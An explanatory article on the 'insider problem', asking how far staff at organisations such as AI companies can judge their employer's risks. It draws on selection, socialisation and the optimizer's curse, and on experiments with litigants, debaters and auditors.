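# The insider problem: can people inside an organisation judge its risks and weigh outside criticism?

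## What is the insider problem?

The insider problem is the question of how far to trust people's judgement of the organisation they work for, especially their judgement of the harm it might do. Insiders, who work for the organisation or take its money, know things about it that nobody else knows. They also chose to join it, depend on it for a living and spend their days among colleagues who made the same choice. An outsider neither belongs to the organisation nor depends on it, but usually knows much less about it. The problem arises in banks, engineering firms and bodies that fund research. Its main setting today is AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models.

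The online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues that an AI company could gamble with human extinction even if almost every employee would rather it did not, because of whom it hires, whom it dismisses and what it lets them know. In the comments, an OpenAI employee who posts as leogao wrote from experience that selective hiring was "very real", since many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, and those who care most often end up stressed and leave. But leogao doubted that the other two explanations applied to OpenAI, which had seldom restricted access to information and, one complicated case aside, did not really fire people for caring about extinction. A critic in the thread, who addressed the company as "you", replied that if worried people stop applying and worried staff feel sidelined, the obvious reading is that OpenAI filtered them out.

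Leogao and the critic each have a reason to distrust the other. The critic can doubt leogao's judgement because leogao stayed at OpenAI, while many of the most worried people, by leogao's own account, leave. Leogao can doubt the critic's because the critic infers a policy from a pattern. Having watched the company roughly double in size every year and fill up with people who brought habits from Google or Amazon, leogao may well attribute the same pattern to growth. Both reasons concern the speaker's position, and neither settles whether OpenAI is safe.

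### The argument and the counter-view

Set out in steps, the insider argument runs as follows.

1. Through hiring, refusing, leaving and promotion, an organisation ends up with staff who already thought well of it, or thought little of its risks, before they saw any evidence from inside. This is selection.
2. Joining moves people's beliefs further the same way, through their role, their colleagues, their pay and their sense of who they are. This is socialisation.
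3. Evidence of danger gets lost or softened on its way to the people who need it. This is information filtering.
4. When someone outside points out a mistake, insiders give the criticism less weight than it deserves, and the mistake survives.
5. Therefore insiders' judgement of their own organisation's risks is unreliable, and it errs mostly towards reassurance.

The word "mostly" matters a lot here. If a company's staff were merely uncertain, some would guess too high and others too low, and the average of a few hundred guesses might be quite good. Bias is an error that leans in one direction, so averaging does not remove it. If the premises hold, a thousand employees who agree that the company is safe may provide little more evidence than the first ten did.

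The premises also differ in how much fault they attribute to individuals, and selection attributes the least. In the essay's toy example, a company chooses between two options. The first has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. The second is certain to lose the company 20 per cent of its market share. A company that cared only about money would regard bankruptcy and the end of the world as equally bad, so it should prefer the first. Now suppose that people's estimates of the 10 per cent risk vary at random, and that the company hires only those whose estimate is low enough to make the gamble look acceptable. Every employee then sincerely favours the gamble, even if none of them reasoned any worse than the applicants the company rejected.

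Socialisation is a more personal charge, since it concerns how an individual's thinking changes after they join. Filtering doesn't require anyone to reason badly. In another of the essay's examples, recognising a danger requires combining three facts, each held by a different team, and the teams seldom talk. The essay's author presents all this as proof that such mechanisms could work, but doesn't claim that they are the main forces inside real AI companies, and accepts that the overall effect of working in one might even be to encourage responsible behaviour.

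Any one of the first three premises would be enough to bias insiders' judgement. The fourth explains why the bias lasts, because a company full of optimists would soon correct its mistakes if it listened well to a competent critic.

Defenders of insiders can set out their case in the same form.

1. Insiders hold relevant evidence that outsiders lack, such as unpublished test results, near misses and what the safety team does all week. This is inside information.
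2. Judging a technical organisation takes knowledge of how its work is done, and most outside critics do not have it.
3. Critics have been through a selection and a socialisation of their own. People who fear a company are likelier than others to write about it, and they too have colleagues and audiences to please.
4. So most outside criticism is mistaken or already familiar to the staff, and an insider who sets it aside is usually right to do so.
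5. Therefore insiders' judgement is a better guide to the organisation's risks than outsiders' judgement.

The two conclusions are compatible, because a biased judge can still be more accurate than an unbiased one. A bathroom scale that reads to the nearest hundred grams but always shows two kilos too little is more accurate than a stranger who guesses weights by eye and is often five kilos out in either direction. The scale becomes more useful still once its owner knows about the error and can correct for it. Much of the disagreement about insiders is about how large their bias is compared with their advantage in knowledge, and reasoning alone can't establish the size of either.

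The two sides directly conflict at the fourth step of each list. Both agree that insiders reject most outside criticism, but one side sees this as a failure to listen and the other as competence. Counting rejections cannot settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how much of the criticism was right.

### Three ways for an insider to fail

People who complain that insiders "can't see" the risks may mean any of three failures. Suppose the evidence supports a one in ten chance of a serious accident at a company. An engineer there may wrongly believe the chance is one in a thousand. She may hear a good argument for one in ten from a critic and not change her estimate. Or she may believe one in ten all along and keep quiet.

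These problems look the same from outside, since in each case the company goes ahead and no employee objects, but they need different remedies. An anonymous survey would reveal the quiet engineer's estimate, but it would only record the mistaken engineer's error. Hiring sceptics would change the spread of beliefs but achieve little if the sceptics then kept quiet. Failing to change one's mind in response to criticism is easy to confuse with holding a wrong belief, but many people start out wrong and change their minds as soon as someone shows them why. It is also a failure only when the criticism is good, because an engineer should dismiss a bad argument.

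Silence can make sense for each person who keeps it. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a company known to dismiss or sideline anyone who dissents. An employee who opposes a decision reasons that if she refuses to go along with it, she will lose her job and her replacement will carry it out anyway. Unless employees and their potential replacements can coordinate, going along looks rational to each of them. The essay argues that this reasoning is too quick to treat refusal as futile. Replacing her takes the company time and gets it somebody less skilled, so refusal has some effect, and the essay recommends it.

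An outsider who wants to learn from insiders needs to know which of these failures is at work. If employees recognise the risks but keep quiet about them, their private beliefs are excellent evidence and only their public statements are weak evidence. Candour does not help when the beliefs themselves are mistaken.

Some employees fit none of the three descriptions. They know that their company is taking a risk, say so, and stay because they think a rival would do worse. One commenter under the essay thought this case at least as central as that of staff who object but cannot stop the company. The commenter called the reasoning sensible for people whose employer really will use its power well, but found it worrying that so many people at so many AI companies believe this of their own employer. If the firms would replace one another, at least the staff of the least responsible one must be mistaken.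 An outsider can work that out without having seen inside any of the firms, but cannot tell from it which firm is the least responsible.

### Merton's two doctrines

Sociologists debated a similar question half a century ago, and the classic treatment is Robert Merton's *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972). Merton described two opposed doctrines. Under the Insider doctrine, members of a group have unique or privileged access to certain kinds of knowledge about it, and their position in society prevents non-members from acquiring that knowledge. Under the Outsider doctrine, non-members have special access because they are detached. His main example was some scholars' call for a "black social science", which he treated as the model for similar claims based on sex, age, religion or nationality.

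The insider argument counts against insiders, so despite its name it is related to Merton's Outsider doctrine. His Insider doctrine favours insiders and corresponds to the counter-view above.

Merton judged both doctrines unstable and inadequate when they rest on membership of a single group, because each person has what sociologists call a status set, meaning all the social positions they hold at once. An AI researcher may also be a former academic, a parent, a shareholder in the company and a friend of three people who resigned from it. Sorting witnesses by employer alone ignores these other positions. Merton concluded that insiders and outsiders have distinct roles, and that social knowledge forms through exchange between them.

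He also noticed that in a polarised period people stop weighing what an opponent has said and instead explain it by the opponent's social, economic, political or psychological position. In the exchange about OpenAI, it is tempting to treat Leogao's report on dismissals as what someone who stayed would say, and the critic's inference as what someone who never worked there would say. Either explanation may be correct, but whether OpenAI dismisses people for worrying about extinction still depends on whom it dismissed and why.

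Merton had already sided with Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, against the strict form of the Insider doctrine. In a 1968 passage that appears in the collection *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*, he agreed with Weber that "one need not be Caesar in order to understand Caesar", but complained that theorists sometimes behave as though they need not even study Caesar. It is fair to hold a company's outside critics to the same standard: they don't need to work there, but they do need to study the company.

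Most people are born into the groups Merton discussed, such as a sex or nationality, whereas employees apply for their jobs, draw a salary and can resign. Selection and pay therefore matter far more in a company. The barrier to outsiders is also more ordinary, since a company could remove much of it by opening its files.

### The outsider within

Patricia Hill Collins, in *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986), described a position that fits neither doctrine. Her first example is the Black women who worked as servants in white American households. In 1940 almost 60 per cent of employed Black women were domestic workers. They cooked, cleaned, brought up the children and saw the family at its most private, but they knew they would never belong to it. Collins recounts an episode from the fieldwork of Judith Rollins, who worked as a domestic for six months. Rollins was eating lunch in the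 kitchen when her employers began a conversation as if she were not there. She took out a pad and wrote field notes for ten minutes, and they gave no sign of noticing.

Collins explained what such a person can learn by drawing on the sociologist Georg Simmel's essay about the "stranger", who is both near to a group and remote from it. People confide in the stranger, who can also see patterns that those immersed in the situation find hard to see. Much of this recurs in later writing on research methods. In victimology, the study of victims of crime, *Lessons from insiders* lists strengths credited to outsiders, including their freedom to ask naive questions and some people's willingness to tell a professional stranger what they would hide from their own circle. It also lists criticisms of outsiders, including that they fail to understand the people they study.

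Collins then turned to her own profession. Following Merton, she described how a newcomer becomes an insider through a long immersion. The newcomer learns the group's unwritten rules and finally converts to its way of thinking. This complicates both lists of premises above, because the counter-view treats the immersion as a source of knowledge, while the insider argument treats it as a source of distortion. An organisation may be unable to give its members the knowledge without the distortion.

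Black women who trained as sociologists were immersed in the discipline but had good reason to stop short of converting to its outlook, since it placed them at the margin of society. Collins argues that this made them more likely to notice what their colleagues took for granted. They saw researchers generalise from studies of white men to everybody else, and they read descriptions of Black mothers that did not match the mothers they knew. Collins supports this with examples but does not measure who makes fewer mistakes. She also says that marginal status is a real problem for many of these women.

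In a company, a recent hire, a visiting auditor or a member of a neglected safety team might come close to being an outsider within. But Collins's sociologists could draw on a culture and a community independent of sociology, while a contractor who hopes for another contract may have the access of an outsider within but still face most of the pressures of an ordinary employee. A job usually brings access, pay and belonging together, though the servants in Collins's example had access and pay without belonging. Porisky and Glas, in *Insiders, Outsiders, and Credible Visitors in Research*, found insider and outsider status to be fluid when they conducted interviews in places ranging from rural villages to diplomatic offices, and they consider a fixed line between the two hard to defend.

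### Inside view and outside view

Psychologists who study forecasting distinguish between the inside view and the outside view, two methods that anyone can use, whether or not they work at the organisation. Taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the people and the remaining steps. Taking the outside view means forecasting from how similar cases turned out in the past. An OpenAI employee who estimates the risk of a launch by counting how many earlier launches went wrong is taking the outside view. A journalist who works through the company's published safety plan step by step to see where it might fail is taking the inside view.

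## How does selection decide what insiders believe?

An organisation's staff are not a random sample of the people who could do its work. Someone with the right skills has to apply, get hired and stay, and she usually has to win promotion to gain much say over what the organisation does. At each of these points, someone who thinks well of the organisation is more likely to continue than someone who thinks it dangerous. The views inside can therefore end up far from the views outside even if nobody changes their mind.

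### Applying, hiring, leaving and promotion

People decide whether to apply to a company using what they can learn from outside, such as news reports, published research and what their friends tell them. An engineer who concludes that the company is reckless probably won't apply, and the company will never know she considered it.

Hiring adds the organisation's preferences to the applicant's, even if recruiters never ask candidates what they think about catastrophe. In the discussion under *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, one participant noted that a company might unknowingly favour a belief because it tends to go with something else interviewers like, such as "culture fit". The same participant warned that whenever a study finds no sign of selection, a determined critic can reply that the real mechanism is more indirect, so no finding could count against the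 theory.

People leave an organisation partly because of what they have seen there. Suppose an engineer joins an AI company believing that it has a 3 per cent chance of causing a disaster. She sees some alarming test results, raises her estimate to 15 per cent and resigns. Her replacement has not seen the results and starts at 3 per cent. If the company surveyed its staff a month later, the answers would be reassuring, partly because the engineer who saw those results had gone. An outsider would be wrong to assume that the staff had seen all the evidence and found nothing to worry about.

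Promotion matters because senior staff make the decisions. A company that rewards people for launching products will tend to promote those who see few reasons to delay a launch, even if it never asks for their opinions on risk. The essay lists both promotion and a related mechanism, in which a company gives each team resources in proportion to how much it helps the bottom line. A safety team could then stay small without anyone deciding to weaken it.

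### Do organisations grow more alike inside?

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider gave the best-known account of this sorting in 1987, in his attraction-selection-attrition model. People are drawn to organisations that suit them, organisations hire people who resemble their existing members, and those who don't fit leave. (Schneider uses "selection" to mean only hiring, which is narrower than its meaning in the insider argument.) He told fellow organisational psychologists in a presidential address that people's attributes are "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior" (recounted in Jackson and Chung, 2008, *The People Make the Place Complicated*).

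The model predicts that the people in an organisation should become more alike over time, but for years researchers did not test for this change. In *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, Oh, Han and colleagues (2018) pointed out that earlier researchers had compared several organisations at a single moment. Those researchers had generally found that colleagues resembled one another more than they resembled people elsewhere. Such comparisons show that organisations differ, but not whether any of them is becoming more uniform. For example, a bank may have more extraverts on average than a laboratory while both still contain every sort of person.

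Oh and colleagues instead collected personality data in several waves, which let them separate the three processes. Staff within organisations became more alike, and organisations became more different from one another, to varying degrees. Hiring contributed most to the similarity within organisations, and attraction contributed most to the differences between them. Staff became most alike in extraversion, while organisations came to differ most in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions.

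Studies of a single stage have found less. In *Do People Make the Place?*, subjects chose between job offers from two organisations. Those who chose one differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but in none of the other needs measured, so the two employers attracted much the same sort of person. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no relationship between similarity of personality and departures. In *Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process*, Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones (1998) tested the model on 681 people in five organisations and found that the link between personality and the intention to quit depended on people's occupation as well as their employer. If the engineers at an AI company resemble one another, part of the resemblance may therefore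 come from their being engineers.

Rossetti (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, describes two possible causes of similarity among colleagues. People move towards work that matches their personality, and the work then shapes their personality. Similarity alone does not show which of these happened.

This evidence gives the insider argument only modest support. Most of these studies measured personality, and *Some Differences Make a Difference* (Jackson, Brett and colleagues, 1991) measured characteristics such as age, length of service and education. The insider argument is about beliefs, and an extravert may think an AI company is safe or dangerous. Selection might act more strongly on beliefs about the employer, because they give a person a direct reason to take or refuse the job, but this is conjecture. A commenter under the essay listed questions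 that would help test it, such as whether an applicant's level of concern about catastrophe usually comes up during hiring, and how many of the employees who have voiced a serious disagreement still work at the company two years later.

### Why people overrate what they chose

An applicant can end up thinking too highly of an employer even if no recruiter screens her. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004), the economist Eric Van den Steen modelled people who choose whichever action they think most likely to succeed. They overestimate some actions' chances of success and underestimate others'. They are more likely to choose an action whose chances they have overestimated, so they tend to be too optimistic about the one they choose.

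Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* describes a manager who estimates the demand for five possible products. Her estimates run from 35,000 to 58,000 units, and she launches the product with the highest estimate. The choice is sensible, but she then plans production and marketing around 58,000 sales, and demand will probably fall short. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this the "optimizer's curse" and showed that it arises even when each estimate is unbiased.

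The same arithmetic applies to choosing an employer. Suppose five AI companies each carry a risk of exactly 10 per cent, and an applicant estimates each one separately. We can measure her errors in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so that an error of any size leaves the estimate between zero and 100 per cent. A risk of 10 per cent has log-odds of −2.20. If her errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about two thirds of her estimates will fall between 4 and 23 per cent. She joins the company with the lowest estimate, which is on average 1.16 below the true value, at −3.36, or a risk of 3.4 per cent. Her estimates for the four companies she turned down average −1.91, or about 13 per cent.

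If every applicant does the same, each company ends up with employees who honestly believe it is about a quarter as dangerous as its rivals, even though all five companies are identical. This is one explanation for why people at many different AI companies all believe their own employer would use its power better than a competitor would, a pattern that worried a commenter on the essay.

Van den Steen derived several other familiar biases from the same mechanism. His agents tend to believe that they will outperform others, overestimate the precision of their estimates, and credit success to their own choices while blaming failure on outside causes. Someone who was confident in a plan will think bad luck is the more likely explanation when it fails. An employee who joined a company because it seemed careful could likewise attribute an accident there to bad luck.

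He called these agents rational because each reasons correctly from her own starting beliefs. Those beliefs differ, and no agent treats the disagreement as a reason to doubt her own. Someone who foresaw the effect could allow for it, but *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* found in four studies that students and managers behaved as though they did not foresee it. The theory implies that people overrate an option even before they choose it, so their overoptimism differs from wishful thinking about a decision already made. If the theory is right, cutting the link between an employee's pay and the company's success would not remove the overoptimism she had when she joined.

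### How a whole firm comes to share a belief

In a second model, published in 2010, Van den Steen turned from individuals to firms and gave two reasons why colleagues come to share beliefs. The first is selection, by both managers and applicants. When a firm's success depends on employees making the right decisions, a manager wants to hire people who agree with her about what those are, since she can trust them to act as she would. Applicants also have reason to prefer a firm whose plans make sense to them. The second is that colleagues work on the same projects and learn from the same results, which brings their beliefs closer still.

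Selection can shape what insiders believe without anyone wanting to suppress dissent. A founder who believes that careful testing makes her product safe will hesitate to hire a head of testing who thinks that no test could. She would see passing over such a candidate as competent hiring. Shared experience also leads colleagues to make many of the same errors. If a company's thousand employees have all watched the same ten products launch without a disaster, their confidence rests on only ten observations.

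*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* applies similar reasoning to human extinction. It gives the example of a company hiring people whose estimates of the risk are low, and suggests that a company could also hire people who are shy about speaking up or whose circumstances make them compliant. Those employees would stay quiet about the risk rather than misjudge it. Employees may also sort themselves into teams by belief, and the teams then have little contact with one another.

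Companies compete, and the essay's author expects the successful ones to have acquired habits that help their profits, much as animals acquire adaptations. The essay doesn't assume that anyone plans this. The鼓 pull of profit should be stronger where competition is fiercer and more money is at stake. But the essay is only an existence proof, and finding out whether a particular company works this way would take evidence about that company.

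### What agreement among the staff is worth

In the hiring example, suppose the true risk is 10 per cent and every qualified candidate estimates it independently. In log-odds, their estimates are normally distributed around the truth with a standard deviation of 1. Only people who put the risk under 5 per cent will join. A risk of 5 per cent has log-odds of −2.94, which is 0.75 below the truth, and about 23 per cent of candidates have estimates lower than that. Their average log-odds are −3.52, or a risk of about 2.9 per cent. The staff therefore believe the risk is less than a third of its real size, although the candidates as a whole were right on average.

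If the true risk is 20 per cent and everything else stays the same, only about 6 per cent of candidates are willing to join, and their average estimate corresponds to a risk of about 3.3 per cent. The risk has doubled, but the staff's average estimate has risen by less than half a percentage point.

| True risk | Candidates willing to join | Average estimate among the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 0.9% |
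| 5% | 50% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 23% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 6% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 3.8% |

As the true risk rises from 5 to 50 per cent, the staff's average estimate rises only from 2.3 to 3.8 per cent. It can never reach 5 per cent, however high the true risk, because nobody who puts the risk that high works there. Promotion could make the average even lower among senior staff. If the company with a true risk of 10 per cent promoted only people whose estimates were under 2 per cent, about a fifth of its employees would qualify, and their average would correspond to about 1.3 per cent.

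Selection also produces agreement among the staff. When the true risk is 10 per cent, their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.48, about half that of the candidates' estimates. When the true risk is 20 per cent, the staff's standard deviation falls to 0.38. An outsider who took close agreement as a sign of good evidence would put more trust in the staff of the more dangerous company.

The number of people who refuse to join is a much better guide to the true risk. Out of a hundred candidates, about 77 would refuse if the true risk were 10 per cent and about 94 if it were 20 per cent. To work out the risk from the staff's average estimate, an outsider would need to know exactly how much risk people will accept. Suppose better pay persuaded candidates to join a company with a true risk of 10 per cent as long as they put the risk under 6 per cent. Its staff's estimates would then average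 about 3.3 per cent, the same as at the company with a true risk of 20 per cent. But about 71 out of a hundred candidates would refuse to join it, compared with about 94 at the more dangerous company.

Refusals are hard to count. A company knows which candidates declined its offers, but nobody has a list of the people who never applied. People also turn down jobs because of the pay, the city or the boss, so a count of refusals is of little use without the reasons. Leogao's remark that many worried people refuse to join OpenAI is the right kind of evidence, but it doesn't include a number.

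The example also assumes that the candidates' errors are independent and cancel out. If they had all read the same alarming book, a high rate of refusal might reflect the book's influence rather than the actual risk. The example leaves out what employees learn after they join. Good inside information would bring their estimates closer to the truth, unless the people who revised their estimates upwards then left.

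### Optimists among AI researchers

There is less direct evidence of selection on beliefs than on personality. AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely course of AI, looked for such evidence in an early analysis of forecasts. It reasoned that people who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it, and that this effect should be stronger among those who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

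The forecasts came from a collection associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher in other areas. AI researchers in turn gave earlier dates than people outside the field. But these groups were small. The statements made since 2000 included 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else.

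AI Impacts concluded that selection probably made researchers' forecasts too early, perhaps by decades. It acknowledged that it could not rule out that AGI researchers gave earlier dates because they knew something their colleagues did not, so it treated the gap between the two groups as a probable upper limit on the bias. It also observed that a group of optimists distorts the overall picture only when its members supply most of the forecasts. They did here, since 80 per cent of the surveys it had recorded were of AI or AGI researchers.

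The analysis is now mainly of historical interest, and it concerns the speed of progress rather than safety. An "optimist" here is someone who expects human-level AI soon, which may make them more afraid of it.

Futurists, who write about the future of technology without necessarily building any, gave slightly earlier dates than even the AGI researchers, though this finding is less certain than some of the others. It complicates the contrast between insiders and outsiders, because writing about a subject seems to attract people with strong expectations about it, much as working on it does.

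### Worried employees and selected critics

Selection can also favour people who think the risk is high. A company with a reputation for taking the dangers of AI seriously will appeal to people who fear them. If the true risk is 10 per cent and a company attracts only people who put it higher than that, the average estimate among its staff corresponds to about 20 per cent in the same model. An outsider who assumed that insiders always understate the danger would then raise an estimate that was already too high.

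Such employees may still be biased about their employer. The commenter who described staff joining to reduce the risk listed some ways they hope to do it, such as using a leading company's standing to argue for good policies, or taking important safety measures that a replacement would not bother with and showing that they are cheap. Someone who joins for these reasons may put the risk from AI at 20 per cent, but she must also believe that the company reduces that risk. She chose the company because she rated it highly in this respect, so Van den Steen's mechanism applies to that belief even if her estimate of the overall danger is too high. Her alarm about AI in general is therefore weak evidence that she judges her own company fairly.

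Critics are also self-selected. In the earlier example, the company's true risk is 10 per cent and its staff's estimates average 2.9 per cent. If only people who put the risk above 20 per cent care enough to write against the company, about 21 per cent of people qualify, and their average corresponds to a risk of about 31 per cent. That is more than ten times the staff's figure, though nobody on either side has lied or reasoned badly. The remaining 56 per cent of people, whose estimates lie between 5 and 20 per cent, a range that includes the true risk, neither join the company nor write against it.

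Agreement among critics is no better a guide to the risk than agreement among staff. If the true risk were only 2 per cent, the critics' average would still correspond to about 26 per cent. There would be fewer critics, since only about 6 people in a thousand would now put the risk above 20 per cent. But a field of 50,000 people would still have about 300 of them, enough for a steady supply of alarming articles about a company with a fifth of the risk.

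## Does joining an organisation change what people believe?

A staff survey cannot show whether employees came to think well of their company after joining or already did. Following the same people for several years only partly solves this problem, because those who turn against the company tend to leave. The best test is to assign people to sides at random. If the two sides then come to believe different things, the roles must have caused the difference. Researchers can hardly assign real careers at random, so they have assigned sides in lawsuits, debates and the sale of a company.

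### Two readings of the same lawsuit

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and several colleagues asked pairs of people to settle a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. One member of each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, adapted from a real case in Texas, and each knew the other had too. Before negotiating, they each wrote down what they thought a fair settlement would be and guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file, with a small bonus for a close guess. The judge had awarded $30,560.

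In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report that plaintiffs' guesses of what the judge would award were on average almost twice as large as defendants'. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were also much more likely to fail to settle, which cost both sides legal fees.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues told some pairs their roles before they read the file. Other pairs read the file and made their guesses first, then learned their roles just before the negotiation. Knowing the roles in advance widened the gap between the plaintiff's guess and the defendant's by $25,491, or 0.93 standard deviations. It also made the pairs less likely to settle.

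The researchers had expected this because they thought it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it, as the economist David Autor explained to his students in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). If they were right, it also matters whether employees see evidence before or after joining. An engineer who studied a company's safety record before she thought of applying has an outsider's estimate to hold on to, but she reads any evidence she sees after joining as an employee.

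The original figure is probably too high. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who learned their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. One of their statistical tests favoured the hypothesis that learning roles first had no effect on settlement, although they judged the replication a success overall. The gap in guesses about the judge's decision also shrank, to 0.39 standard deviations. Hippel and Hoeppner attributed the failures to settle to people giving more weight to legal arguments that helped their own side.

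### Debaters who argue the side they are given

Students who play litigants for a few dollars may not take the task very seriously, but competitive debaters do, and tournament organisers already assign them to sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. In each round the organisers announced a motion, such as one regretting the European Union's introduction of free movement, and the debaters had 15 minutes to prepare without research.

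Just before the speeches began, the debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. One statement was that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. The debaters also estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. Because this excluded their own debate, it measured their faith in the case rather than in their own skill. Finally, they divided some money between two charities, one with a cause related to the motion.

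At the start of the tournament, before debaters knew the motions or their sides, those who would later support a motion and those who would oppose it held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, supporters gave the facts that favoured the motion a probability 7.2 percentage points higher than opponents did. They also rated its chances of winning in the other rooms 5.9 points higher. Answers to the charity question showed no clear difference before the debate and a small one after it.

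Listening to the other side for an hour did not close these gaps. After the debate, the gap in factual beliefs was 5.1 points and the gap in confidence was slightly larger than before, though either change could have been due to chance. The debaters had been listening, since those at the two online tournaments could now name an average of 3.5 arguments for the opposing side, up from 2.8. The next day, the factual gap was still about 80 per cent of its size straight after the debate.

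Preparing for the debate was part of the cause. Debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explained 14 per cent of the gap in factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the gap in confidence. The debaters seem to have treated the arguments they found as a fair sample of all the arguments. An engineer who spends three months making the case for launching a product could easily do the same.

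### Do they believe what they say?

People who represent a side may exaggerate in public without believing what they say. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for a difference between public and private judgements. They began with 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, who read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Some read that the company had hired them, and the rest that they worked for an outside investor. The company's auditors approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the investor's. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

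The effect is modest, but the auditors had no real client to please. They also had good reason to be careful, because their previous employer, Arthur Andersen, had recently collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The evidence on private beliefs comes from two further experiments with members of the public. A buyer and a seller, each with an agent, negotiated over a company called E-Settle. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenters a valuation, which they were told to make as impartial as they could. A panel of eight professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their valuation was within $3 million of that figure. In the first of these experiments, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers'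 agents at $9.8 million. In the second, the averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

Some agents in the first experiment received a share of what their client gained, some hoped for more work from the client, and some received a flat $9. The form of payment made no detectable difference to their private valuations, but with only 56 agents in six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The experiment still suggests that people can become biased without a financial stake, because the agents on a flat fee favoured their client even though they gained nothing by it.

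Paying for accuracy did not remove the bias in any of these studies. The rewards were small in the lawsuit and the company sale, but at the online tournaments Schwardmann and colleagues varied the prize at random between €5 and €50. The larger prize had no visible effect on the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 to 5.0 points, though that might have been chance. The adjudicators answered the same questions without a side to defend. When the prize was €50, debaters' expected winnings were about €2 per question lower than the adjudicators', a loss that someone who was only bluffing would have had no reason to accept.

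Expecting to have to persuade others can be enough to change what people believe. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people bet on how well they had done in an intelligence test. Those who knew they could earn money by convincing others of their ability were about 6 percentage points more confident.

Averaged over the three measures, the effects among debaters were about a fifth of the size usually found in laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may have picked topics that divide people easily, and that journals may have preferred striking results.

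The adjudicators' factual beliefs lay roughly midway between those of the two sides, so each side had moved by about 3.6 points, which near 50 per cent is about 0.14 in log-odds. By a rough calculation, the same shift in log-odds would lower an employee's estimate of a risk from 10 per cent to 8.8 per cent, and a shift of typical laboratory size would lower it to about 6.5 per cent. Selection had a larger effect in the earlier hiring example, where the staff's average was 2.9 per cent, but that example was invented. Nobody knows whether beliefs about a disaster shift as easily as beliefs about an opinion poll.

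### Can people notice the bias in themselves?

E-Settle's agents knew that their role had affected them, but they underestimated by how much. In the first experiment, they rated the bias in their private valuations at an average of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but these were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the second experiment, the buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.61 million, but they were $2.6 million too low. The sellers' agents thought it had raised theirs by $1.14 million, but they were $2.4 million too high.

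They were also poor judges of their own accuracy. In the second experiment, 57 per cent of the agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25 per cent of the valuations were.

Warning people about the bias does not seem to help much. When Babcock and colleagues told litigants about it, its size did not change. The litigants expected to see it in their opponents but seemed to think themselves immune. The debate adjudicators, who were mostly experienced debaters, were good at predicting it in others. At the online tournaments, they expected a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs, and the actual gap was 7.8. So members of a community can keep talking themselves into things even when the community knows that they do.

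Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the process that leaves professionals unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them "moral seduction". An employee who says she has allowed for her incentives is probably sincere. If she is like the agents, she has corrected in the right direction but not by enough.

One simple exercise did bring the two sides' guesses closer together. Babcock and colleagues gave the lawsuit to 49 pairs of business students and asked about half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the judge's award. Among the pairs who made no list, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average, and 35 per cent failed to settle. Among those who did, the average gap was $4,676 and 4 per cent failed to settle.

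Surprisingly, writing a short list achieved what an hour of hearing the other side did not. Perhaps the debaters heard each opposing argument as something to rebut, while the students had to think of the arguments against their own side. Two litigants who agree on a figure can still both be wrong.

### Owning part of the company

Many employees also hold equity in their employer, in shares or options whose value depends on its commercial success. Suppose an engineer owns $1 million in shares, and delaying a launch would cost her $100,000 of that. She might support the launch to avoid the loss, even though she thinks it is dangerous. Her equity would then have changed her behaviour but not her beliefs. It could also change her beliefs, because wanting the launch to be safe may lead her to accept a reassuring test result at once but spend a week looking for mistakes in an alarming one.

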